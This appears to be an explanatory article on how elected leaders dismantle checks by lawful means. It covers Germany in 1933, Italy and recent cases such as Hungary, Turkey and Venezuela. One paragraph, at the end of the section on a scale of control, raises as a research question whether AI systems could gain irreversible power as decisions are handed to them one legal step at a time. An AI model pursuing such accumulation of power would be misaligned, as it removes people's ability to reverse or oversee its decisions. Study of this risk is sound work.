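# Legal routes to autocracy through elections and executive aggrandizement

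## What does it mean to become an autocrat by legal means?

An autocrat is a ruler who governs without effective limits and whom the public cannot vote out. Many autocrats took power by force or inherited it. Others took office lawfully, then used statutes, appointments, referendums and sometimes a new constitution to remove whatever could restrain them. Germany in 1933 is the best-known case. Since about 2000, scholars have observed similar processes in Venezuela, Turkey, Hungary, Poland and many other countries, usually with far less violence and with elections still being held.

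The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele named this method in *Autocratic Legalism* (2018). An autocratic legalist wins an electoral mandate and then uses formally valid law to dismantle the constitutional limits he inherited. Scheppele later explained in the IACL-AIDC Blog's *The Diseases of Constitutional Democracy* that she had adapted the phrase from Javier Corrales, who had written about Venezuela. She worried partly that outside observers see elections continuing and no laws broken, and conclude that the country is tolerably healthy.

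### What the checks prevent

Democracies restrain the executive (the president or prime minister and their ministries) through several institutions, each of which blocks a different kind of abuse. *Backsliding*, by the political scientists Haggard and Kaufman, groups these institutions into elections, basic rights and "horizontal checks", the restraints that one part of the state places on another.

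A legislature keeps the executive from making law and spending public money on its own authority. Its members can vote down bills, summon ministers and investigate what a government would prefer to hide. Haggard and Kaufman, who studied sixteen countries, judge that an elected leader probably cannot concentrate power without controlling the legislature. A loyal majority can leave these powers unused, and it can also rewrite the law on judges, confirm the leader's nominees and change the rules of the next election.

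Courts hold the executive to existing law. A judge can release a critic whom the police arrested without grounds, put a barred candidate back on the ballot, or annul a decree that exceeds the president's powers. This works only while officials obey the judgment and the government cannot replace the judge.

A free press keeps a government from controlling what voters know about it, but a government can use payments to restrict coverage without a censorship law. Levitsky and Way's *Competitive Authoritarianism* reports that in Peru under Alberto Fujimori, private television stations took up to $1.5 million a month from the state intelligence service and in return limited their coverage of opposition parties.

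Fair elections keep a leader from staying in office against the voters' wishes. They depend on everything described above and more. Scheppele's prerequisites include neutral election officials, a range of effective parties, and police and security services that answer to the law. A leader can therefore make an election unfair by undermining these conditions, without tampering with ballots.

In political science, a veto player is any person or body that can block a change in law or policy by refusing consent. A captured institution is a court, regulator, broadcaster or agency that keeps its legal form but serves the ruling party. A captured constitutional court is still legally a veto player, but the government no longer expects it to block legislation.

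### The vocabulary of decline

The slow removal of these checks is usually called executive aggrandizement, a term from Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016). An elected leader stays in office and weakens the checks one by one, mostly through legal channels. Each change is either put to some sort of vote or decreed by a freely elected official, so the leader can present it as the people's will. For example, Rafael Correa, who won the presidency of Ecuador in 2006, asked voters the next year to approve a constitutional assembly, and 82 percent did. The assembly sent the sitting Congress into permanent recess and took over its functions. In 2008, 64 percent of voters approved the new constitution.

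Democratic backsliding is the wider term. Bermeo applies it to any state-led weakening or removal of the institutions that sustain an existing democracy, which includes military coups as well as aggrandizement. Haggard and Kaufman apply it only to the actions of elected governments, which excludes coups. Under either definition, a country can backslide and remain a democracy, as Botswana did. The V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg scores countries with the help of thousands of experts, and its annual survey, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), records that Botswana dropped from a liberal to an electoral democracy in 2021. Voters ended nearly six decades of one party's rule in 2024, and V-Dem now counts the country as a U-turn, its term for autocratization that halts and gives way to renewed democratization.

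Autocratization means any sustained move away from democracy, including in a country that is already autocratic. Nord and colleagues count 44 autocratizing countries in 2025, up from 12 in 2005.

In a self-coup, an elected leader quickly and openly breaks the law by suspending the constitution or seizing powers that belong to the legislature or the courts. Fujimori did this in Peru in 1992, when he closed Congress with the army's support. He may have wanted much the same things as a leader who proceeds by referendum, but he gave up the claim to be acting within the law.

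Competitive authoritarianism describes a type of regime, whereas the terms above describe a process. Levitsky and Way define it as a civilian government with real elections, in which opposition parties campaign and occasionally win, but which are so unfair that those parties compete at a severe disadvantage. For example, Mexico's 1994 election was technically clean, but the ruling party admitted to spending thirteen times as much as its two main rivals combined.

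V-Dem's category of electoral autocracy is broader. *Regimes of the World (RoW)* (Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg 2018) counts a country as a democracy only if it scores above 2 on 0-to-4 scales for both multiparty elections and free and fair elections, and above 0.5 on a 0-to-1 index of electoral democracy. A country that falls short on any of these measures but still holds multiparty elections for its executive and legislature is an electoral autocracy. The label doesn't show how far below the threshold for democracy a country is. Kazakhstan was an electoral autocracy at the end of 2025, although Levitsky and Way had cited it years before as a place where elections no longer settled who governed.

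### How the methods changed after the Cold War

Bermeo sorted backsliding into six forms and asked which of them were becoming more common.

| Form | What happens | Trend up to about 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended coup | Officers or other state elites oust the executive and set no date for leaving | Falling |
| Executive coup (self-coup) | An elected leader suspends the constitution outright | Falling |
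| Election-day fraud | Officials stuff ballot boxes or falsify the count | Falling |
| Promissory coup | Plotters oust an elected government and promise elections soon | A growing share of successful coups |
| Executive aggrandizement | An elected leader weakens checks one at a time | Rising |
| Strategic election manipulation | Incumbents tilt the contest long before polling day | Rising |

Bermeo's evidence is strongest on the sudden methods. Five elected leaders carried out executive coups in the 1990s, but only Niger had one between 2000 and 2013. The rate of successful coups against democracies fell almost to zero in the early 2000s before rising slightly. The share of successful coups that came with a promise of elections rose from 35 percent before 1990 to 85 percent afterwards. A diplomat she quotes said that "only amateurs steal elections on election-day." Election observers broadly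 agreed that open fraud had declined, but they reported harassed opponents and disqualified candidates more often.

She gives examples of aggrandizement (Turkey, Ecuador, Senegal, Ukraine and others) but no count. However, *How to Lose a Constitutional Democracy* (Huq and Ginsburg, 2018) similarly concluded that over the previous quarter-century the risk of sudden collapse had declined and the risk of gradual decay had risen sharply. The finding about coups holds up less well for recent years, since *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) counts eleven in Africa between 2020 and 2025.

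Bermeo argues that leaders turned to legal means in response to incentives. Donors began to cut aid after coups, and monitors began to watch polling stations. Foreign governments rewarded elections, legislative majorities and lawful procedure, so ambitious leaders learned to work through them.

She thought the change was, on balance, good news, because the newer forms are easier to reverse. Gradual decline leaves some institutions standing. An opposition can win power back as long as some electoral competition continues, and people can organise where civil society still has a little room. She also found that the autocracies that replaced fallen democracies had become shorter-lived and milder, though she left open whether the change of method was the reason. She saw a real drawback too, because a slow slide gives opponents no single outrage to rally around.

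Bermeo's most recent examples came from late 2015. In Venezuela the opposition had just won a supermajority in the legislature, and in Ecuador Correa had announced that he would not run in 2017. Correa did leave, and V-Dem still classed Ecuador as an electoral democracy in 2025. Winning back the legislature was not enough to restore democracy in Venezuela, which Nord and colleagues now place among the least democratic countries in the world. Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founding director, partly supports Bermeo's general point. According to a summary of his work by Re: Russia, he finds that autocratization today moves more slowly than it did in the twentieth century and typically stops short of the same violence and consolidation. He also finds that the present wave has lasted longer than that of the 1930s and reached many more countries.

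### Three senses of "legal"

A leader who says he has broken no law may mean any of three things. He may mean that a measure is valid in form, because the body with authority to adopt it followed the prescribed procedure. He may mean that an independent court upheld it, which requires judges who were free to strike it down and whom the government could not punish or replace. Or he may mean that it is consistent with the constitution's purpose. Scheppele argues that a constitution should keep democracy self-sustaining, so that people can go on choosing their leaders, holding them to account and replacing them. On this view, winning an election does not give a leader the authority to disable the next one.

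In a hypothetical country, the constitution requires an electoral commission but leaves its membership to ordinary statute. The governing party, which has 55 percent of the seats in parliament, introduces an Electoral Efficiency Act. The Act ends the terms of all seven commissioners, lets the prime minister appoint their successors to twelve-year terms, and allows the new commission to strike a party off the ballot for any error in its accounts. Parliament debates and passes the bill, the president signs it, and the official gazette prints it, so the Act is valid in form.

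The opposition challenges the Act in the constitutional court. A year earlier, the same majority had lowered the judges' retirement age, and the prime minister had filled eight of the eleven seats. The court upholds the Act by eight votes to three. The government can now cite the judgment abroad, but no independent court has approved the Act, since the eight judges owe their seats to the party whose law they were reviewing. The Act lets the government decide who may run against it. Elections will take place on schedule, but the one party capable of replacing the government may be missing from the ballot.

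Purpose is the hardest of these tests to apply. Established democracies change their electoral laws all the time, as Bermeo points out, and a bad motive is difficult to prove. Some of the institutions that leaders attack were corrupt or undemocratic. A government can also defend each clause by pointing to a respectable democracy that has a similar one, even when the clauses are harmful in combination. Scheppele's most demanding version of the test asks what democratic publics should want if they followed liberal commitments to their conclusion. Critics can object that this writes one political philosophy into every constitution. That objection is much weaker against her simpler requirement that voters must remain able to replace the government. The invented Act fails that requirement.

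Formal legality can also mislead because officials choose whom to prosecute. Levitsky and Way use the term "legal repression" for cases where officials apply tax, libel or corruption law in a technically correct way, but only to opponents and not to friends. When the Russian oil magnate Mikhail Khodorkovsky began to finance opposition groups in 2003, the government jailed him on tax charges.

### A scale of control

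Lawful methods can yield very different amounts of power. At the low end, the governing party gets a tilted playing field, as in competitive authoritarianism. The opposition can campaign and sometimes win, but the governing party uses state money, friendly broadcasters and selective prosecution to make that unlikely. Every incumbent has patronage jobs to hand out and gets on television more easily, but Levitsky and Way call the field uneven only when such advantages seriously handicap the opposition's ability to organise and compete.

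An executive without effective checks is further up the scale. Parliament passes what the leader sends it, judges uphold it and no agency investigates. The leader can still lose an election. A country can reach this stage without first having a tilted electoral field. In the United States, for example, Nord and colleagues' score for legislative constraints on the president fell by a third in 2025, while their electoral measures stayed stable.

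A ruler at the top of the scale has near-total control and can no longer be removed by voters, legislators, judges, party colleagues or generals. What Levitsky and Way call full authoritarianism comes close to this. Their "closed" regimes, such as China and Saudi Arabia, have no democratic institutions at the national level. In their "hegemonic" regimes, repression, exclusion of candidates or fraud has removed all doubt about who will win elections. Even where voters cannot remove the leader, however, insiders may be able to, as the Soviet Communist Party did with Nikita Khrushchev in 1964.

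Laws alone are probably not enough to make a ruler a full autocrat. Levitsky and Way argue in *The New Competitive Authoritarianism* (2020) that competitive politics persists partly because many autocrats lack the coercive and organisational capacity for hegemonic rule. Scheppele, writing about Russia and Venezuela, observed that the pretence of constitutional government seems to last a little over a decade before the force behind it becomes visible. A coercive backstop is force of this kind, which a ruler either uses or holds in reserve in case law and votes fail.

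Researchers who study the risks of AI ask whether a leader could reach the top of this scale by lawful steps, because a leader whose AI systems did the work of officials, police and soldiers might no longer need their cooperation. They also ask whether AI systems themselves could reach it lawfully, since governments and firms could hand decisions over to them one legal step at a time until nobody could take those decisions back.

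## Was Hitler's path to dictatorship in 1933 legal?

Hitler's path to dictatorship was only partly legal. President Paul von Hindenburg used his constitutional powers to appoint Adolf Hitler chancellor in January 1933. Two months later the Reichstag, the elected house of the German parliament, voted to let Hitler's cabinet make laws on its own. In between, his government shut elected deputies out of parliament and took over state governments by decree, while his followers beat and killed opponents. Lawyers and historians disagree about how much these breaches matter, because the decisive vote would have reached the required majority without them if every deputy who voted yes had still done so.

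### A strategy of legality

Hitler first tried to take power by force, but his putsch in Munich in November 1923 collapsed when police fired on his marchers, and a court convicted him of treason. After his release he rebuilt the National Socialist (Nazi) party to fight elections, though it kept a private army, the SA (stormtroopers), that fought rivals in the streets. He described the new plan in September 1930 as a witness at the treason trial of three army officers. In testimony quoted in *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933* (Schneider, 1953), he said that the constitution laid down the methods but not the goal, and that once the party had won its majorities it would reshape the state to fit its own ideas. In 1942 he told companions that he had wanted a lawful takeover to avoid trouble with the army.

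By then the Reichstag was already losing its role as lawmaker. Article 48 of the constitution of the Weimar Republic, the democracy founded in 1919, let the president take emergency measures when public order was in serious danger. According to the text in German History in Documents and Images' *The Weimar Constitution (August 11, 1919)*, he could suspend seven basic rights and call in troops, but he had to report each measure to the Reichstag, which could annul it. Heinrich Brüning of the Catholic Centre Party became chancellor in March 1930 without a majority and came to govern mainly by emergency decree. The Reichstag passed 98 laws in 1930, 34 in 1931 and only 5 in 1932, while there were 42 emergency decrees in 1931 and 60 in 1932.

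These decrees were formally valid, although an article written for breakdowns of public order was now used to make ordinary economic policy. Parliament had also handed over its powers before. Morsey (1992), in *Das »Ermächtigungsgesetz« vom 24. März 1933*, counts 136 emergency decrees and six enabling acts (laws that let a cabinet legislate) between 1919 and 1923, and argues that they accustomed Germans to seeing the Reichstag bypassed.

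### Prussia and the chancellorship

Prussia held about three-fifths of Germany's population and its largest police force. A coalition under the Social Democrat Otto Braun governed it until 20 July 1932, when Chancellor Franz von Papen used an Article 48 decree to depose the ministers and run the state himself as commissioner. He cited deadly street fighting between Nazis and Communists. He also placed Berlin under military emergency rule, and the ministers did not resist by force. In October the constitutional court, which was still independent, found the takeover partly unlawful. It accepted a temporary commissioner but ruled that Braun's government kept its legal standing, including Prussia's votes in the Reichsrat, the chamber that represented the states. Papen kept control of the police despite the ruling.

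Hindenburg's appointment of Hitler on 30 January 1933 is the step least open to legal objection. Article 53 let the president choose the chancellor. Article 54 required a chancellor to resign if the Reichstag withdrew its confidence, but Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag on 1 February, before it could vote on this. The Nazis were the largest party, with 196 seats won in November 1932. The Social Democrats and Communists together had 221, but they were bitter enemies. Only two other Nazis sat in the cabinet, and Papen, now vice-chancellor, expected to use Hitler's mass support for his own ends.

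The new government soon overrode the court's ruling on Prussia. A decree of 6 February stripped Braun's ministers of their remaining powers and gave Papen the state's votes in the Reichsrat. The ministers sued the next day but resigned in March and dropped the case, so no court ruled on the decree.

Hermann Göring, one of the two Nazi ministers, took charge of the Prussian police and enrolled stormtroopers as auxiliaries. Evans (2007), in *Coercion and Consent in Nazi Germany*, doubts that this was lawful, since Göring's own authority in Prussia rested on the disputed takeover. He adds that even a valid appointment could not have legalised the auxiliaries' later actions. State prosecutors brought many thousands of cases against stormtroopers during 1933, and Hitler had all of them quashed. The killing had begun by 5 February, when Nazis shot dead the Social Democratic mayor of Stassfurt.

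### The Reichstag Fire Decree and the March election

On the night of 27 February, an arsonist burned the Reichstag. The next day Hindenburg signed the *Decree of the Reich President for the Protection of the People* (German History in Documents and Images). It suspended all seven constitutional articles that Article 48 allowed a president to suspend, including those protecting personal liberty, free expression and the right to assemble. The president had the authority to issue the decree, and ministers countersigned it as the constitution required.

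The decree departed from the constitution in its duration and use. Article 48 allowed only a temporary suspension, but this one ran "until further notice" and stayed in force until 1945. Its stated purpose was defence against Communist violence, but the police also arrested Social Democrats, and within days they were holding thousands of people from both parties without charge. The Reichstag could have annulled the decree, but no Reichstag sat until 21 March.

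In the election of 5 March, officials counted the votes and the opposition parties stayed on the ballot, but the police had banned left-wing newspapers and meetings, and stormtroopers had beaten the Centre politician Adam Stegerwald at a rally. The Nazis won 43.9 percent of the vote and their partners, the German National People's Party, won 8 percent. This gave the coalition a narrow majority, enough to pass ordinary laws but well short of what it needed to amend the constitution.

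A second section of the decree let the national government take over any state that failed to keep order. Hitler's cabinet used it in March to install commissioners in nine states, including Bavaria, Saxony and Württemberg, often after local stormtroopers had staged the disorder. This gave the Nazis control of the Reichsrat, whose delegates voted as their state governments instructed.

### The Enabling Act and its arithmetic

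Hitler had wanted an enabling act since at least November 1932. The interior minister, Wilhelm Frick, at first copied the act of December 1923, which let the cabinet take whatever measures it thought necessary. The draft grew within a week. The final version, in German History in Documents and Images' *The Enabling Act (March 24, 1933)*, allowed the cabinet to pass full statutes, including ones that departed from the constitution, and to approve budgets, loans and treaties without parliament. On paper, it protected the Reichstag and Reichsrat as institutions, left the president's powers alone, and would lapse in April 1937, or earlier if another cabinet replaced the present one.

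To amend the constitution, Article 76 required two-thirds of the Reichstag's legal membership to be present and two-thirds of those present to vote yes. The Reichstag had 647 members, so the quorum was 432. With 538 deputies voting on 23 March, the Enabling Act needed 359 votes. It received 444, with 94 against.

The yes votes came from 288 Nazis, 52 German Nationals, 72 members of the Centre Party, 19 of its sister party, the Bavarian People's Party, and 13 deputies of smaller parties. All 94 no votes came from Social Democrats. The government had barred the 81 Communists, most of whom were in jail or in hiding. Another 26 Social Democrats were absent because they had been arrested or had fled. Two deputies from parties that supported the act were also absent.

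The table applies Article 76 to the actual vote and to some alternatives. The "missing opponents" are the 81 Communists and 26 Social Democrats, who in these cases attend and vote no.

| Case | Present | Yes votes needed | Yes votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 538 | 359 | 444 | Passes with 85 to spare |
| Missing opponents attend | 645 | 430 | 444 | Passes with 14 to spare |
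| Centre votes no | 538 | 359 | 372 | Passes with 13 to spare |
| Centre and Bavarian People's Party vote no | 538 | 359 | 353 | Fails by 6 |
| Missing opponents attend, Centre votes no | 645 | 430 | 372 | Fails by 58 |
| Missing opponents attend, Bavarian People's Party votes no | 645 | 430 | 425 | Fails by 5 |
| Social Democrats and Centre stay away | 372 | – | – | No quorum |

The act would therefore have passed even with every opponent present, as long as nobody else changed sides. In a full chamber, fifteen supporters switching to no would have defeated it, but with the 107 opponents missing, it would have taken eighty-six. The arrests made the result far safer for the government, and they also showed wavering deputies what might happen to them.

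The Centre's vote was decisive because the Bavarian People's Party would probably have found it hard to vote for Hitler if the Centre, its larger Catholic partner, had refused. In the chamber as it actually sat, the Centre needed that party's votes as well as its own to stop the act. In a full chamber, the Centre's 72 votes would have been more than enough. The Centre could also have joined the Social Democrats in a boycott, which would have left the Reichstag without a quorum.

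Frick saw that deputies might boycott the vote, so on 20 March he proposed a rule change that would count deputies absent without an excuse as present. The Reichstag adopted it on the day of the vote, and only the Social Democrats objected. Schneider considers the change a plain breach of Article 76 and argues that parliament had already abandoned the constitution by adopting it. The government did not end up needing the new rule, because the Social Democrats attended and voted.

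### How lawyers have judged the act

Göring, who presided over the Reichstag, made two errors in calculating the required majority when he announced the result. He left out the Communists, giving the legal membership as 566, and then took two-thirds of that figure twice, declaring that 252 votes were enough. By his method, the coalition could have amended the constitution with its own 340 deputies. Evans considers the act's passage illegal because Göring left out the Communists, and says the size of the majority does not make it legal.

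Schneider applies the legal doctrine of 1933 and comes closer to finding the Enabling Act valid. He accepts that barring the Communists was unlawful. Even Hans Frank, Hitler's former lawyer, later called it absolutely unconstitutional. But Schneider thinks jurists of the time would have asked only whether two-thirds of the legal membership was present, and it was. They would also have accepted the act's content, since most lawyers agreed with the leading commentator, Gerhard Anschütz, that Article 76 allowed any change at all, even to democracy itself. Anschütz was answering Carl Schmitt, who had argued in 1928 that a power to amend the constitution could not be used to destroy its basic structure. West Germany's 1949 constitution included the kind of limit Schmitt had proposed.

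The Reichsrat is a more serious problem for anyone who thinks the act was valid. It let the bill through without objection the same evening. But commissioners from Berlin had taken over the states that the Nazis did not already govern, and Papen's delegates cast Prussia's votes in defiance of the court's ruling of October 1932. In practice, the cabinet controlled the body that was meant to protect the states and was considering the cabinet's own bill.

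The appearance of legality, however flawed, helped Hitler a great deal. Arnold Brecht, a senior official who had represented Braun's Prussia in the Reichsrat, believed that judges and civil servants would probably have defended the republic against an open coup. Once the president had appointed Hitler and parliament had voted, they saw no choice as officials but to obey.

### Why did the deputies vote away their own power?

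In many accounts, deputies voted for the Enabling Act because they were afraid. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Spectators cheer as Hitler leaves for the Reichstag*, SA stormtroopers and SS men stood inside the Kroll Opera House, where the Reichstag was meeting, and a crowd outside threatened trouble if the act failed. Hitler told the deputies that they were choosing between peace and war, which Evans reads as a threat to set the SA on anyone who opposed him. Evans also describes a month of attacks on Centre Party meetings and thinks such intimidation helps explain why the party wanted a treaty between the Vatican and the new regime to protect Catholic life.

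The sociologist Ivan Ermakoff finds this explanation incomplete. In Politika's *Abdication and political collapse*, he points out that the Social Democrats faced more violence than the Centre did, yet every one of them who could attend voted no. They still had something to lose, since some had considered abstaining, hoping to reach an accommodation with the regime.

Ermakoff also rejects the defence that Hitler had deceived the deputies. Centre politicians, including the party's chairman, Ludwig Kaas, in early March, had warned in public that the Nazis wanted a monopoly of power. A confidential party memo also discussed what had happened to Italy's Catholic party under Fascism. Ermakoff doesn't accept that the deputies secretly agreed with Hitler either, because their meetings before the vote were anguished. Brüning called the bill the most monstrous demand ever put to a parliament.

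In Ermakoff's own explanation, a few members of a threatened group have firm views, but most are unsure and do not want to expose themselves by acting alone, so they try to work out what the others will do. The group can settle on a common position when some members commit themselves publicly and others follow, or when everyone makes the same guess about where the group is heading. Kaas told his deputies that no one could bear the responsibility of an individual vote and that the vote had to be "depersonalized". Christine Teusch, Helene Weber and Joseph Wirth spoke against the bill in the party meeting that afternoon but voted for it with the rest of their party a few hours later.

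Promises helped unite the group. Brüning later recalled that Hitler and Frick had agreed to a letter restoring the civil liberties suspended after the fire, and that Kaas pressed for it when it didn't arrive. They assured him that it had already been delivered to the opera house, which was untrue. Brüning placed this episode between readings of the bill, but the second reading took about three minutes and the third about one, so Schneider thinks it happened during the three-hour recess before Kaas announced the party's support.

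Ermakoff's comparison with the Social Democrats shows that fear did not determine how a party would vote, but not that the Centre would have voted yes without it. His account depends on danger, because deputies who faced no reprisals would have had much less reason to hide in a unanimous vote. Intimidation explains the strain on the Centre, and Ermakoff adds a plausible reason why that strain ended in a united yes. His evidence for what individual deputies were thinking is thinner, and Kaas's remark comes from the notes of one of them, Clara Siebert.

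### From the Enabling Act to August 1934

The cabinet now made almost all the laws. *National Socialism (1933–1945)*, a short history by today's German parliament, counts 986 laws issued by the government after the Enabling Act, against seven from the Reichstag. Other organisations disappeared within months, largely through force. Stormtroopers occupied trade union offices across the country on 2 May. The government banned the Social Democratic Party in June and arrested about three thousand of its leading members. When some people in the Berlin suburb of Köpenick resisted with arms, stormtroopers seized five hundred Social Democrats and tortured them so badly that ninety-one died.

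Hitler also forced his own allies, the German Nationals, to disband. Their leaders complained to him on 30 May about attacks on their members, and he threatened them with a three-day bloodbath if they did not dissolve their party. They dissolved it within weeks. The Centre Party did the same in early July, and on 14 July a cabinet law made the Nazi party the only legal one. The police and the SA detained perhaps 100,000 people without trial in 1933, and Evans puts deaths in custody at six hundred or more. The number of people in the camps then fell sharply, partly because the ordinary courts had taken over the imprisonment of opponents. In 1935 state prisons held 23,000 inmates whom the authorities classed as political offenders.

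The one-party law was formally valid only on a very narrow reading of the Enabling Act, under which it was enough that a body called the Reichstag still existed, even though voters could no longer choose between parties. The government also escaped other limits in the act. When Alfred Hugenberg, the German National leader, left the cabinet in June, jurists decided that it was still the "present" cabinet, as the act required, as long as Hitler led it. A law of February 1934 abolished the Reichsrat, which the act had expressly protected.

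The government could answer the objection about the Reichsrat by citing a further law, passed by the Reichstag in January 1934, that let the cabinet create new constitutional law without the old restrictions. However, voters had approved that Reichstag's members on a single list after the government had outlawed every rival party, so the claim to legality now rested on the results of earlier coercion.

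At the end of June 1934 Hitler had the SS shoot the SA's leaders and conservatives such as the former chancellor Kurt von Schleicher, all without trial. Days later the cabinet issued a law declaring the killings legal. On 1 August, with Hindenburg dying, it passed another law that joined the presidency to the chancellorship. Hindenburg died the next day. The Enabling Act had said that the president's powers would remain unaffected, so any legal validity the merger had came from the January law. Papen later claimed that he had never signed the merger law, although the official gazette printed his name beneath it. The armed forces swore personal loyalty to Hitler, and about 90 percent of voters approved the merger in a plebiscite on 19 August.

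Until then the president could in law have dismissed Hitler, and no other official had that power.

### Italy, 1922–26

Benito Mussolini had taken a similar route a decade earlier, more slowly and with fewer legal obstacles. In October 1922 thousands of armed Fascists converged on Rome. The prime minister asked King Victor Emmanuel III to declare martial law, but the king refused and appointed Mussolini, whose party held 35 of the 535 seats in the Chamber of Deputies. The king had the power to make this appointment, and parliament confirmed it with a vote of confidence. Parliament could also change Italy's constitution by ordinary law, so Mussolini never needed the two-thirds majority that Germany's constitution required.

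Mussolini first changed the electoral system. The Acerbo law of 1923 gave two-thirds of the seats to whichever list came first, if it won at least a quarter of the vote. In the election of April 1924, Fascists attacked opposition candidates and voters, and Mussolini's lists took about 65 percent of the vote, so the bonus made little difference. When the Socialist deputy Giacomo Matteotti denounced the violence in parliament, Fascists kidnapped and murdered him. Most of the opposition walked out of the Chamber in protest and waited for the king to act, but he did nothing.

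In January 1925 Mussolini told the Chamber that he took responsibility for everything that had happened, and he began to dismantle what remained of parliamentary government. A law of December 1925 made him answerable only to the king. In November 1926 the government dissolved the opposition parties, and the Chamber expelled the deputies who had walked out. But Mussolini never removed the king, Victor Emmanuel, who dismissed him and had him arrested in July 1943, when Italy was losing the war and the Fascist Grand Council had turned against him.

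## Which steps remove the checks on an elected leader?

Hitler and Mussolini needed violence to remove much of their opposition. Elected leaders since the late 1990s have more often used reforms that look like ordinary government business, such as a new retirement age for judges or a redrawn electoral map. Each reform weakens one check, and most make a later one easier. The order varies from leader to leader. According to *Autocratic Legalism*, Hugo Chávez in Venezuela, Rafael Correa in Ecuador and Viktor Orbán in Hungary replaced their constitutions soon after taking office. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey and Vladimir Putin in Russia governed for years before their plans for structural change became clear.

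### Courts

A government can change a court's majority by adding judges, without dismissing any. Suppose an eleven-member court usually rules against the government by six votes to five. If parliament adds four seats and the governing party fills them with its supporters, the government will usually win by nine to six. Erdoğan and Orbán both enlarged their constitutional courts. Each also let individual citizens bring complaints there, and the prospect of many more cases gave them a respectable reason to add judges. Scheppele writes that critics could not tell whether the reforms compromised the courts or strengthened them.

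A lower retirement age removes the most senior judges. Hungary promoted judges by seniority, so the oldest were often presidents of the lower courts, and forced early retirement vacated nearly half of those posts. A 2017 Polish bill targeted court presidents more directly by giving the justice minister six months to dismiss them. New appointment rules then determine who fills the vacancies, and longer terms keep the new judges in place after the party that chose them loses an election.

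A government with loyal judges can rewrite election law or prosecute critics with much less risk of losing in court. This is one reason some leaders target the constitutional court first, although Orbán needed three years to capture Hungary's.

### Electoral rules

A ruling party that draws the electoral map can pack opposition voters into a few districts, which the opposition wins by huge margins, and spread its own voters so that they win many districts narrowly. It can also make registration harder for rival parties. Either change weakens voters' power to replace the government and may give the ruling party a bigger majority in the next legislature, perhaps big enough to amend the constitution alone.

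Such laws work best with a friendly court. In Benin, after Patrice Talon became president in 2016, a compliant legislature passed election laws that obstructed opposition parties, according to Riedl, McCoy and colleagues in *Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries*. The Constitutional Court approved the laws, and the elections of 2019 and 2021 went ahead with no real opposition. After one of Talon's main allies left the court to pursue other ambitions, the court ordered the electoral commission to let opposition parties compete in 2023.

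### Officials who investigate and count

A prosecutor decides which cases reach a judge, and an auditor decides which spending to examine. If both are loyal to the leader, the leader's allies can misuse public money with little fear of trial, while opponents face charges over small irregularities. This removes investigation as a check on the executive, so the government can more easily use public funds to pay for favourable news coverage.

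Election commissions approve candidates, count votes and hear the first complaints, so a partisan commission can block a rival long before polling day. In Hungary, Orbán replaced both neutral experts and opposition figures in public institutions and gave their successors longer terms, so that his influence would outlast his government.

### Media and civil society

Governments are large advertisers. When ministries and state companies move their advertising to loyal outlets, a critical newspaper loses income, and a businessman close to the ruling party can buy it cheaply. This happens without a censor banning anything, and the owner can blame the market. A captured legislature also helps, because it will not investigate a corrupt takeover. Voters then hear less about the government's failures, so the governing party can win the next election or referendum more easily.

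Administrative rules can weaken associations that monitor elections, give legal help or organise protests. A law may require every group to register again, name its donors and open its accounts to tax inspectors. A small group then spends much of its time on compliance, donors who fear exposure stop giving, and an official can suspend the group over a late form. With fewer such groups, there will be less documentation and smaller protests if the government later rigs an election or ignores a term limit.

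Individual opponents also face economic pressure, losing jobs, leases or welfare benefits for technical reasons. They understand the threat, but they have little to complain about to a human rights court because, as Scheppele points out, most courts do not treat economic security as an enforceable right.

### Term limits

A term limit forces even a popular president to leave, and it gives ambitious colleagues a reason to build their own support before he leaves. Without a limit, the leader has time to replace the remaining judges and commissioners as their terms end. Leaders have removed limits through the legislature, by referendum and through the courts. Chávez lost his first referendum in 2007, partly because his proposal kept the limits on governors and mayors. He won two years later with a proposal that removed their limits too.

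### Harmless clauses, harmful combinations

Poland's government defended its judicial reforms by saying it had taken all of them from the laws of other European Union members, though it did not say which ones. Scheppele accepts that such comparisons may be accurate, but objects that a leader can copy one feature of a foreign system and leave out the rules that keep it harmless there.

Her main example concerns electoral districts. American politicians gerrymander, or draw districts for partisan advantage, but each of the fifty states draws its own map and districts must be nearly equal in population. Germany lets district populations differ from the average by up to 15 percent, but it also allocates party-list seats so that each party's total matches its share of the national vote. A leader who combined American gerrymandering with Germany's variation in district size, but left out both countries'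 protections, could steal an election.

A hypothetical country with 10 million voters and 100 districts shows how a government can win most of the seats with a minority of the vote. The government draws fifty districts of 85,000 voters where its support is strong and fifty of 115,000 where it is mostly weak, all within the German limits on district size. It wins the fifty small districts and five of the large ones with 55 percent of the vote in each, and takes 35 percent in the other forty-five. This gives it 55 of the 100 seats with just under 45 percent of the national vote. If the districts were all the same size, the same percentages would add up to 46 percent of the vote, so most of the advantage comes from where the boundaries are drawn and a little from the unequal sizes. Under Germany's system, the list seats would reduce the party's share of parliament to about 45 percent.

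It is hard to judge whether voters could still remove a government under the combined rules, especially when it mixes useful changes with harmful ones in an omnibus bill.

### Four pathways

Which tactics a leader can use depends on what he starts with. Riedl and colleagues compared fifteen countries and identified four pathways.

| Pathway | What it requires | Countries studied |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative capture | A disciplined party or coalition that controls the legislature | Hungary, India, Moldova, Poland, Serbia, Turkey |
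| Plebiscitary override | A popular president without a legislative majority, discredited parties, and courts that let a referendum go ahead | Ecuador, Venezuela |
| Executive power grab | An opposition and institutions too weak to respond | Tunisia; Brazil and Malawi, where resistance succeeded |
| Elite collusion | Weak, personal parties whose leaders will trade offices, and a weak civil service and civil society | Benin, Guatemala, Indonesia, Nicaragua |

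In legislative capture, the governing party passes laws that weaken the courts and other institutions. A president whose party can't pass such laws may try plebiscitary override, in which he asks voters to approve either a new constitution or an assembly to write one. If he wins, he can hold new legislative elections, gain a majority and then use legislative capture, as Chávez did.

A leader who resorts to an executive power grab usually has neither a legislative majority nor enough support to win a referendum. A power grab is the least lawful of the four and depends heavily on the security forces. In 2021 Tunisia's president, Kais Saied, dismissed the prime minister and closed parliament. The army backed him from the start, and he ignored protests from judges. He then used a referendum to approve a new constitution. In Brazil, Jair Bolsonaro had no legislative majority and did not control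 judicial appointments or the election authorities, and voters removed him after one term.

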